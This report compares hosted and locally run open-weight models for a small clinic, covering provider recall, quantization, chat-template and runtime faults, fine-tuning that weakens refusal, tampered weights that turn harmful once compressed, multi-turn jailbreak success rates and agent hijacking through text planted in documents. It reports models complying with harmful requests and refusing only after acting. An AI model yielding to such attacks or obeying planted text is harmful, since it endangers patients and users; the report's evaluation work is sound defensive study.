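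The provider of a hosted model can learn from conversations that went wrong. Anthropic took real conversations about suicide and other struggles, which users of older models had submitted through the feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered appropriately in 91 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also has internal procedures for handling concerns from users or third parties. If someone running gpt-oss-20b on a laptop gets advice to sleep off an overdose, OpenAI doesn't find out unless somebody reports it, and the user may be too ill to do so.

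### What developers leave to the user

OpenAI calls its document on gpt-oss a model card rather than a system card because other people will build and maintain the systems around the model. It says that developers and enterprises will in some contexts need extra safeguards to replicate the "system-level protections" of its own products. A person running the model on a laptop is neither a developer nor an enterprise, but has no one else to add those safeguards. OpenAI also states that the gpt-oss models are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease.

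OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model in two sizes. Guard models are separate classifiers that check text against a policy the user writes. TechInformed reports that the two models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and can be impractical to run all the time because of the computing power they need. Either one could replace some of the filtering that a local copy lacks, if somebody installs it, writes the policy and decides what happens when it flags text.

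A clinic that uses a hosted model through an API also has to build some of these protections itself. Anthropic runs its crisis detection in its consumer app. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarizes company policies, Anthropic requires businesses that build mental health apps on Claude to include real crisis resources. The hosted column of the table therefore describes what an individual gets from a finished app. The four doctors would be choosing between a workstation and a business service. The business service may come without the banner, the consumer prompt or the trusted contact, but its provider could still repair the model.

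### The recall problem

That ability to repair a model is the hardest part of a hosted service to reproduce locally. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to the app's default model that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. Users received the update automatically. A provider can also switch a model off. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that Anthropic abruptly disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after a US export control order of June 12, 2026.

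The gpt-oss model card warns that attackers could remove a released model's safety training and that OpenAI would then be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access." OpenAI would also be unable to fix or recall local copies with an accidental fault, such as a tendency to give the wrong maximum dose of paracetamol.

A drug company can recall a faulty batch of paracetamol because it knows which wholesalers received it, and patients can check the number on the packet to see whether theirs is affected. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear about a fault, because it doesn't see users' conversations. It also doesn't know who holds the weights, since download counts don't identify anyone and many copies come from Ollama or repackagers. SentinelLABS notes that people also convert weights to new formats, retrain them and build them into other products where the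 developer will never observe them. An affected copy may no longer carry the original name.

Someone who finds a machine running a local copy may be unable to shut it down. SentinelLABS notes that a cloud company can disable a server in its own data center, but that often no one can intervene on a home network.

The developer can still withdraw the file, publish a corrected one and announce the problem. The owner then has to hear the announcement, work out that it applies to their copy despite its different name, and download several gigabytes. A clinic also has to repeat its tests. Runtimes could make this easier by checking for safety notices, much as some programs already contact Hugging Face to check whether their copy of a model is current. The notices would not reach a machine that its owner keeps offline for privacy.

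### Does provider monitoring protect patients?

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports a case that is a reason for caution about concluding that hosted use is safer. A 29-year-old woman told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and she later died by suicide. She used an older version, and OpenAI has since added trusted contacts and safety summaries. Those changes are a fair defense of the current service, but they are little evidence that hosting itself makes a model safer. The published evidence for the newer safeguards comes mostly from the companies' own tests of what the software does, which don't measure whether fewer people die.

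Monitoring also requires someone else to process the conversation, and in ChatGPT's case that can include human reviewers. Some people will write to a local model because nobody is watching, and would otherwise write to no one. Whether hosted use protects more people depends on how many such people there are. Suppose a hosted app gets 60 percent of the people who report an overdose to seek help, and a local model gets 40 percent. The hosted app then helps more people only if more than two thirds as many are willing to tell it about an overdose as are willing to tell the local model. Nobody has measured these quantities. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so monitoring doesn't stop everyone from talking about it.

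For someone willing to use either the hosted consumer app or a local copy, the app is probably the better choice in a crisis. The model may answer badly in either, but in the app a banner or a friend may still make up for it. These backups help less than their number suggests, because the model and the classifier can both miss an indirectly worded message.

The argument is much weaker for the clinic. The safeguards described so far are meant to detect misuse and people in danger, and a doctor who asks for a summary of a referral letter is neither misusing the model nor in danger. If the letter concerns a patient who took an overdose, a consumer app might mistakenly show the doctor a helpline. The Fable 5.1 instructions list six kinds of automatic reminder that Anthropic can send to the model, for example when a classifier fires. Their names refer to images, cyberattacks, system warnings,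 ethics, intellectual property and long conversations, but not to medical accuracy. If the model misreads 500 mg as 5,000 mg in the letter, nothing in this system is designed to detect the error.

Even the provider of a hosted medical AI service, with complete logs, may not know how often its answers are wrong. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes a study of 271 million questions that US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence, a hosted service that answers from the medical literature. Of the physicians' questions, 33.1 percent concerned treatment and patient management. The study did not establish whether the answers were accurate, how often clinicians acted on them or whether patients did better. A hosted provider has the advantage of being able to sample conversations, but a clinic benefits only if the provider has doctors check the answers.

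The same article shows a possible drawback of the logs. Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records.

Clinics can reduce this exposure with a contract that limits how long the provider keeps data, but the same limit restricts what the provider can check. The terms differ even between models from one company. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5, whereas *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists "no data retention" as a feature of Claude Opus 5. A provider that keeps nothing can still correct the model and run a classifier during a conversation, but it cannot link messages sent on different days or reconstruct what the model told a doctor three weeks ago. The clinic would have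 to keep that record itself, as it would with a local model.

Corrections can also make things worse. Fable 5 was a newer, more capable model, but its handling of suicide was weaker. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic tested for these problems and published them, which is more than most clinics could do, but its tests do not cover a particular clinic's referral letters. API customers can often avoid unexpected changes by using a dated version of a model until the provider retires it.

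Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, tested a local model as a stable alternative. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to identify the age of brain bleeds from the text of CT reports. On 100 test reports it scored 0.845, nearly matching the hosted GPT-4o's 0.850, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. It did worst on chronic bleeds, scoring 0.46 to GPT-4o's 0.48, though the test included only six such cases. A hosted provider might improve that score without being asked, while the local model will keep making the same mistakes until the hospital retrains or replaces it.

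## How compression, settings and modification change the tested model

A local model's weights stay fixed until the owner replaces them, but the weights on the clinic's workstation may differ from the ones the developer tested. Developers usually report results for the full 16-bit weights, run with their own software and settings. The clinic runs a compressed copy, often made by someone else, in a runtime with its own default settings. Each of these differences can change an answer, and most produce no error message.

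### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with a small integer and keeps one scale for a whole block of weights. If *w* is the original weight, *q* the integer and *s* the scale, then

w ≈ s · q

Four bits can represent sixteen integers, for example −8 to 7. In the block of four weights below, the largest is 0.70, so dividing it by a scale of 0.1 gives exactly 7.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
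|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original *w* | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Stored integer *q* | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Restored *s · q* | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The two large weights come back almost unchanged, the third is 25 percent too big, and the fourth becomes zero. With 8 bits, the scale could be 0.7 ÷ 127, or about 0.0055, and the fourth weight would come back as 0.022. Real formats use larger blocks, often of 32 or 64 weights, so one unusually large weight makes the scale coarse for every other weight in the block.

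No single error of this size matters, but a model adds up the effects of billions of them. When two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, the errors can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured how often this happens in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Even the 8-bit copies, which predicted ordinary text as well as the originals, reproduced only 7 to 35 percent of replies word for word. On 3 to 10 percent of harmful requests, the verdict on whether the model had complied also changed. These changes went both ways and roughly canceled out. One changed answer is therefore poor evidence that compression has made a model less safe, and a fair comparison needs rates over many prompts.

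At 4 bits, Kaya found two net shifts in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 prompts written to get around safety training, down from 45.0 percent for the original. The compressed copy also refused more harmless requests phrased in the same style, so its judgment had not improved. Under a harder probe, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2 percent of requests, up from 18.0 percent. The third model showed no significant shift.

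Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have caused the shift. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights gave an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the shift, and halving the errors left slightly more than half of the shift in Llama-3.2-3B. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding, which differs between formats. Q4_K_M, the format SentinelLABS found on nearly half of exposed machines, shifted neither model, but a 4-bit build for Apple's MLX software, with the same number of bits per weight, shifted Qwen2.5-3B. A clinic with a Mac could easily download a model in either format.

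*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for copies that would pass an ordinary quality check but be less safe than the original. In nine of 51 combinations of model and format, text quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. The largest drop was 68 points, in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose text-quality score rose by 8 points. By contrast, Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies after further safety checks. At 2 bits, the refusal rate changed by up to 16 points and three of six copies failed.

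On this evidence, Q4_K_M is a sensible default for a small machine, and there is more reason to be wary of an AWQ or GPTQ file. But both studies used models of at most about 7 billion parameters, so their figures don't apply directly to the 26-billion-parameter model on the workstation.

### Compression and medical accuracy

Large models lose little medical accuracy when compressed. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek model with 65 billion parameters answered 44.1 percent of MedQA exam questions correctly at full precision, 44.5 percent at 8 bits and 41.6 percent at 4 bits. Memory use fell from 127 GB at full precision to 66 GB at 8 bits and 37 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy scored as well as the original on one test of finding medical terms in text.

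Heavy compression reduces accuracy more in smaller models. *MedPsy* (2026), which introduces two small medical models for phones, tested six formats and chose Q4_K_M for both. Below 4 bits, the model with 1.7 billion parameters lost accuracy about twice as fast as the one with 4 billion, and the paper advises against using the smaller model for medical purposes at that level of compression. A 3-bit copy of the larger model (2.0 GB) beat an 8-bit copy of the smaller one (2.1 GB), so someone with a fixed amount of memory may do better with a larger model compressed more heavily.

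*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) is the most directly relevant study of clinical models, but also the hardest to interpret. It tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At 8 bits, no exam score fell by more than 1.9 percent of its original value. At 4 bits, it reports that the score of BioMistral, a medical model, fell by 19.7 percent on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. This was a drop from 21.3 to 17.1 percent correct on questions with four options, where guessing would get about 25 percent. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 17.8 percent before any compression. Scores below chance suggest that the models received the questions in an unsuitable format or that the scoring software misread their answers, so the drop is weak evidence of lost medical knowledge.

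Their refusal results are more useful. Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3 percent of 450 harmful medical requests at full precision and 30.7 percent at 4 bits, while its exam scores barely changed. This agrees with Kadadekar's finding that quality and refusal can change independently. Twagirayezu and Mitra also report a 27 percent fall in the same model's score on emergencies, but this rests on 19 conversations that the model graded itself. Refusal at full precision ranged from 10 to 75 percent across models, a far larger difference than any effect of compression, so the choice of model matters more than the choice between 8 and 4 bits.

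Quantizing a model to 8 bits can also damage it. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), one memory-saving 8-bit method failed on two 70-billion-parameter models, although simple rounding to 8 bits had not caused such damage. Researchers have also proposed ways to repair safety training during quantization, including *Q-resafe* (2025) and *Q-realign* (2026), but these help a clinic only if whoever made the model file applied them.

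### Faults in the chat template and the runtime

Many local runtimes use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and most of what the runtime needs into one file. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that the file also holds the chat template, a small program (about 250 lines for Gemma 4) that whoever repackages the model can edit.

A model learns to refuse in conversations that use its own template, and it may refuse less reliably in any other format. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to three unmodified models with and without parts of the template. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced harmful output.

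| Model | Correct template | Role markers missing | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 22.3 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 48.8 | 33.9 |

The weights were identical in every column. The role markers also separate the clinic's standing instructions from the text of a referral letter, so without them a model may be less likely to prioritize the instructions over the letter.

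Without the proper chat template, ordinary answers can also get worse. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), the proper template raised the share of valid answers on a job-application task from 62 to 78 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 29 to 58 percent for Gemma 2 2B. But in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the chat template lowered benchmark accuracy on all six models, so the researchers left it out. A published benchmark score may therefore come from a prompt format that no chat program uses.

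Template mismatches are common in popular files. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* page describes a free program that checks templates, and reports its developer's September 2026 survey of 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 185 that the program could compare with the source model, 26 (14 percent) produced a different prompt. Most of the differences appeared when the model had tools available. Four of the 26 differed only then, so a clinic could find no problem in ordinary chat but have trouble after connecting the model to patient records. One faulty file came from Qwen itself, so downloading from the model's developer does not rule the problem out. Ollama can introduce another difference because it replaces some templates it recognizes with its own versions.

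The runtime can also have bugs. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an error in vLLM that cut Gemma 3's accuracy on a common-sense benchmark by nearly 30 percent without any warning. In one example, the model had to add up a food order costing $29. Under the faulty runtime, it wrote the right price for each item, then added the wrong numbers and got $100. Developers spent months looking in the wrong place before tracing the error to the code that controls how much of the earlier text the model uses. A dose calculation could go wrong in the same way, with every line looking plausible.

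Gu and colleagues collected 90 such silent errors from vLLM and another runtime, SGLang, and analyzed the 70 that developers had closed. About a quarter came from the code or settings for a particular model, including its chat template. The collection includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't be used to estimate how often users encounter them.

### Temperature and chance

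The temperature setting, *T*, controls how often the runtime picks a less probable next token. The runtime in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1, they have about 78, 20 and 2 percent at 0.5. At 0, the runtime always takes the most probable token.

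Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent decisions on 5.1 percent of the requests, refusing in one run and at least partly complying in another. At temperature 1, this rose to 23.6 percent. The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. All 15 requests about self-harm were stable, but they came from test sets of openly harmful requests, so they offer limited reassurance about far less clear-cut messages, such as the laptop user's about a cold remedy and low mood.

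Higher temperature makes a model's behavior less predictable, but not always more harmful. In Larsen's tests, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because some replies became incoherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that Llama-based models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral-based models showed no clear effect.

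Developers often recommend settings, and NobodyWho's post describes users copying them by hand from a web page. GGUF files can now include the settings, but many omit the order in which the runtime should apply them, so the runtime uses its own default. Two people with the same file may therefore get different behavior without having chosen it.

### When the record does not fit

Suppose one of the four doctors sends the model a 6,000-token record, a 200-token system prompt and a 50-token question asking whether the patient can have amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The input comes to 6,250 tokens. The runtime has a context window of 4,096 tokens, which must also hold the reply. If the reply needs 400 tokens, only 3,696 remain for the input:

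6,250 − 3,696 = 2,554 tokens too many

If the software cuts from the front, it removes the system prompt and the first 2,354 tokens of the record, including any allergy list near the top. If it keeps the system prompt, it removes the first 2,554 tokens of the record, which still include the allergy list. Cutting from the end of the record would keep the list but remove the latest visits, where a colleague may have noted a new reaction to penicillin. In every case the model receives readable text and can reply fluently but wrongly that the record mentions no allergy.

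Ollama removes whole messages. According to faun.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a commercial course, it drops the oldest first, keeps system messages where it can, and reports no error to the user. If the doctor pasted the record at the start of the conversation and then asked several questions, Ollama would drop the record first.

Ollama's documentation is inconsistent about the default context window. The *FAQ* gives 4,096 tokens for all hardware, while *Context length* says the default depends on graphics memory, with about 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. The 16 GB laptop gets about 4,000 tokens according to either page, which is one thirty-second of the length to which Google verified MedGemma 2. The clinic's 64 GB Mac could have any of the three defaults, and the command "ollama ps" shows which one is in use. Other software has its own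 settings. Anyone who copies the sample configuration in Docker's *Configuration options* gets a 4,096-token window and a temperature of 0.7.

Enlarging the context window takes one setting but uses more memory. To reduce this, Ollama can also quantize its working memory for the conversation. Quantizing it to 8 bits halves its size, with what Ollama calls a very small loss of precision. Quantizing it to 4 bits saves three quarters, but the loss may become more noticeable in the long texts that need a larger window.

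### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, and a clinic might use it to teach a model its own style of notes. Before Mansuri and colleagues fine-tuned their brain-bleed model on 2,000 real reports, it scored 0.667, well below GPT-4o. Training it on reports generated by GPT-4o instead did not improve the model. One version trained on the generated reports found bleeds in 8 of 19 reports that described none, compared with 1 of 19 before fine-tuning. Its training reports all described a bleed, which probably caused the extra false positives.

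*Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (Chuang, Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with dental notes. Fine-tuning helped the models find more of the relevant details but also made them extract information they should not have. A second round of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, corrected much of this.

Twagirayezu and Mitra tried to repair their five 4-bit models with 1,000 MedQA training questions, but four of them then did worse on MedQA itself.

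Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the new examples are harmless. Budathoki and colleagues trained small models on everyday instructions using distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In a test of unsafe behavior, Gemma 2 2B complied with 16 percent of requests before this training and 51 percent after it. When the researchers removed the chat markers from the training examples but kept them in normal use, the figure was only 19 percent. However, this version improved little on ordinary instructions, where its score rose from 22.4 to 23.6, compared with 30.2 for the version trained with the markers. Removing the markers also gave incomplete protection, since on another test Llama 3.2 3B went from 12 to 30 percent without them and to 40 percent with them.

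*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* suggests another way to limit the damage. When the researchers trained models on answers the models had written themselves, safety declined only slightly. They conclude that most of the harm comes from unfamiliar content and little from the training process itself. This is a problem for clinics, because they fine-tune models to teach them unfamiliar material.

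Both of these studies used general data, so although they make it likely that harmless medical training can weaken refusal, they don't show by how much. The low refusal rates of two medical models, BioMistral and Meditron, in Twagirayezu and Mitra's tests don't show this either, because neither model had received the instruction training in which models usually learn to refuse. Mansuri and colleagues did not test refusal. Their tool has little to refuse because it answers yes or no for each type of bleed, but refusal would matter if the hospital later gave staff the same fine-tuned model as a general assistant.

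### Altered copies and what a checksum proves

Popular open-weight models also circulate online in versions with their safety training removed. A clinic that wants the developer's version needs to know where its file came from, and the file's name is weak evidence of that.

Of the 400 popular repositories in the *ggufdoctor* survey, 71 named no source model and 59 named one that no longer exists on Hugging Face. Users therefore could not look up the original model for about a third of the repositories. Most of these are probably honest copies with careless labels, but a user has no easy way to tell.

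A checksum can show that a clinic's download is complete and identical to the publisher's file. An algorithm such as SHA-256 calculates a short fingerprint from every byte of the file, so changing a single byte produces a different fingerprint. The clinic compares its result with the one the publisher lists. A match doesn't show who the publisher is, what model they started from, or how the file behaves. Someone who has taken over the download page can also replace both the file and the checksum, and the two will still match.

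Compressing a model changes its bytes, so Google's checksum for the 16-bit original cannot verify a stranger's 4-bit copy. The clinic can instead use a 4-bit file from the developer, which Google offers for Gemma 4, or check the original and compress it on its own machine. Compressing it locally is still risky if the original is untrustworthy. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates that tampered weights can look harmless at full precision but produce harmful behavior once quantized. Safety tests therefore have to use the compressed file.

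Unlike a checksum, a signed provenance record can show who built a file and from what, but many files still lack one. The *ggufdoctor* program comes with checksums but no provenance record, so a clinic that installs it to check a model's template has to take the program partly on trust. Even a signature would not prove that the program is safe, and PyPI warns that it distributes packages without auditing them.

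A checksum of the weights also doesn't cover the runtime, its settings or any template the runtime substitutes. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically and applies them when the user restarts it. The runtime can change while the model file's checksum stays the same, so a clinic that wants to know when to retest also needs to record the runtime's version and settings.

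## How open models differ in resisting pressure and handling crises

A clinic can record its model file, template, runtime and settings and still not know how the model behaves in a difficult conversation. Reviewers often call a well-behaved model "robust", which can refer to any of three separate abilities: refusing harmful requests even when the user keeps pushing, responding safely to someone in danger, and correcting a false medical premise instead of answering as though it were true. Responding safely to someone in danger usually means directing them to help and seldom means refusing anything.

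Suppose the person with the laptop writes that antidepressants don't interact with cold remedies and asks only how much to take. Some cold remedies contain dextromethorphan, which can cause a dangerous reaction called serotonin syndrome when taken with several common antidepressants. A safe reply has to correct that claim before it mentions a dose.

Most public rankings of open models measure refusal and contain little about how models handle crises or false premises. Refusal is the easiest of the three to score.

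### Cisco's attack tests

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. Each model received 1,024 single messages designed to obtain prohibited output. In a separate test, an attacking model held conversations of about five to ten turns and adapted its messages to the replies. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtained what the attacker wanted.

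| Model | Developer | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% |

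Every model did worse in conversation, where the average failure rate rose from 13 to 64 percent. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two to ten times, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

They attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety. Another explanation is that a model with one billion parameters, by far the smallest in the test, often loses track of the conversation or can't write anything harmful enough to count. Four of the other seven models resisted single messages better than Gemma did, which doesn't suggest that Gemma's safety training was unusually strong.

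The scoring is also rough. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and Chang and colleagues warn of errors in both directions. They report 499 conversations "across all models", or about 62 per model, which would give a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points. But they also describe 96 harmful goals with five approaches to each, or 480 combinations, so 499 may be the number per model, which would reduce the margin to about 4 points. Either way, the difference between Gemma and Mistral is real, but the difference between Qwen and Llama is too small to rank them.

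Cisco ran the test with its own product, and according to the paper, the findings are meant to show "the value of professional AI security solutions". Cisco benefits when the figures are alarming, though that doesn't make them wrong.

In May 2026, Cisco published a similar test of 15 closed models, which users cannot download. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports attack success rates in conversation from 7.89 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. The median is 16 percent, compared with 67 percent for the eight open models.

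The two medians are not comparable, however. The later test used different prompts, about twice as many per model, and measured success per attack, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The 2025 paper describes success as a property of the whole conversation. If 16 percent of attacks on a closed model succeeded, between about 16 and 78 percent of its conversations could have included a success, depending on how the successes were spread.

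A retest of one model shows that attack success rates depend heavily on how the test is run. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models*, a 2026 blog post, reports that attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 14.17 percent of the time with single messages and 79.59 percent in conversation. Both rates are about double those of 2025. The published weights had not changed, so the increase must come from the test or from how Cisco ran the model. The 40-point rise in the conversation rate is almost as large as the 51-point gap between the open and closed medians.

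Cisco's public leaderboard grades models on such results. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that it averages a model's resistance to single messages and to conversations, and calls 70 to 84 percent "good" and 50 to 69 percent "fair". By that formula, gpt-oss-20b would score 77 on the 2025 figures. On the later ones it would score 53 and rate as "fair", even though it gave way in four out of five conversations.

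The blog post also reports that attacks in conversation succeeded against the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard guard model 91.84 percent of the time and against the larger one 78.57 percent. Both did worse than the ordinary model of the same size. OpenAI doesn't intend the guard models for chat, so these results don't measure how well they classify text. But the word "safeguard" in their name isn't a good reason for a clinic to choose one as an assistant.

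### Government tests and current releases

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests open models by running downloaded weights, much as a clinic would. Its 2025 evaluation tested three DeepSeek models with publicly available attacks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models complied in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the US models. The US models included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, so openness alone does not explain the gap.

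CAISI also has an interest in the result, since it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose announcement quotes the commerce secretary's conclusion that "American AI dominates". But an independent test of a newer model is consistent with CAISI's findings. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports attack success rates of 98 to 100 percent against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested.

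Results for another Chinese model were less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model's safeguards "mixed". GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than US ones.

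CAISI tested the US models in that comparison with their developers' external safeguards switched on, while GLM-5.2 was protected only by its training. This makes the comparison between the models themselves uneven, but the setup matches what users get.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without objecting.

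In the most recent comparison of open models, dated December 3, 2026, the testing company Arena ran 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times each on 15 models acting as agents with access to tools. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that the models complied in about 15 percent of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, complied least often, in 3.6 percent of runs, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4 percent. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied most often, in 44.2 percent of runs.

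In 29.5 percent of cases, the model refused only after taking an action. On a system connected to patient records, a refusal after a database query may come too late.

### Size, developer and settings

These results do not give the four doctors a simple rule for choosing a model. Larger models are not reliably safer. In Cisco's later attacks, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss gave way in 61 percent of conversations, compared with 80 percent for the 20-billion version. But among the closed models, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano gave way to about 12 percent of attacks in conversation, half the rate of the full GPT-5.4.

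A developer's record is somewhat more informative. DeepSeek's models did badly in all three tests that included them, over about eight months. Other developers' results varied by model and test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't resist cyber requests in July, but its successor came second out of 15 in December. MiniMax came last in Arena's test but near the top in a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article, describes the pilot.

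That pilot tested 23 open and four closed models on single questions and concluded that open versus closed "is not the fault line". Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), however, reports that open-weight models fared worst when acting as agents. Both results can be true, since a model that declines to answer a question may still carry out a task. For a clinic, the scores of individual models are more useful than either generalization.

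Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversation from 88 to 43 percent. Several open models, including Qwen3, have a similar switch. It is uncertain whether the switch has the same effect on them, but a clinic that turns reasoning off to get faster answers may be running a less resistant model than the one in the ranking.

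The rankings also tend to omit the models a clinic would run. Cisco's leaderboard lists three sizes of Gemma 3 but neither Gemma 4 nor MedGemma 2. Google's scores for Gemma 4 may not hold for MedGemma 2, because further training can weaken refusal even when the training material is harmless. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for the clinic's Mac. Its weights would take about 1.4 TB at 4 bits, more than twenty times the Mac's memory.

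### What attack scores tell a clinic

Much of an attack score measures situations that a clinic will never meet, because doctors and most patients are not trying to trick the software. Of the 96 categories of conversation tests on Cisco's leaderboard, five concern suicide or self-harm, and three concern unsafe medication, medical procedures or health practices. The other 88 include ransomware, gold trafficking and film piracy.

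If all categories count equally, about 92 percent of the score is unrelated to health. The eight health-related categories contain too few attacks for separate scores to mean much. In the test of closed models, most categories had five attacks per model, so these eight would have about 40 in total, with a margin of error of up to 15 points.

Even so, a well-meaning patient can put the same kind of pressure on a model as an attacker. Someone who wants to die may ask for a method, get a refusal, and ask again in other words. Someone dependent on a sedative may keep explaining why their case is different. Multi-turn attack tests resemble these conversations more closely than single-question tests do, so an attack success rate above 80 percent is a good reason not to let a distressed person use a model unsupervised. A difference between 40 and 50 percent is weak grounds for choosing one model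 over another.

Repetition matters too, because a local program usually has a button that generates a new answer. In Arena's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash went along with 44.2 percent of single runs, and with 68.3 percent of requests at least once in five tries. If each try had been an independent draw, five tries would have succeeded about 95 percent of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 0.95

The lower actual figure means the failures cluster. The model refused nearly a third of the requests every time, and was much more likely to comply with some of the others. A clinic that tries a worrying question once and gets a refusal learns something, but less than it would from five tries.

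Resistance to agent hijacking matters in clinical work even if every patient and doctor is honest. In this attack, text planted in an email, calendar entry or document diverts a model from the task its user gave it. A clinic's referral letters come from outside, and staff are unlikely to read every line of a 40-page attachment before asking for a summary. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open models against attacks tailored to it, though not as long as closed US models. GLM-5.2 ran on data-center hardware, and the results may not apply to a smaller model on a workstation.

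### Users in danger

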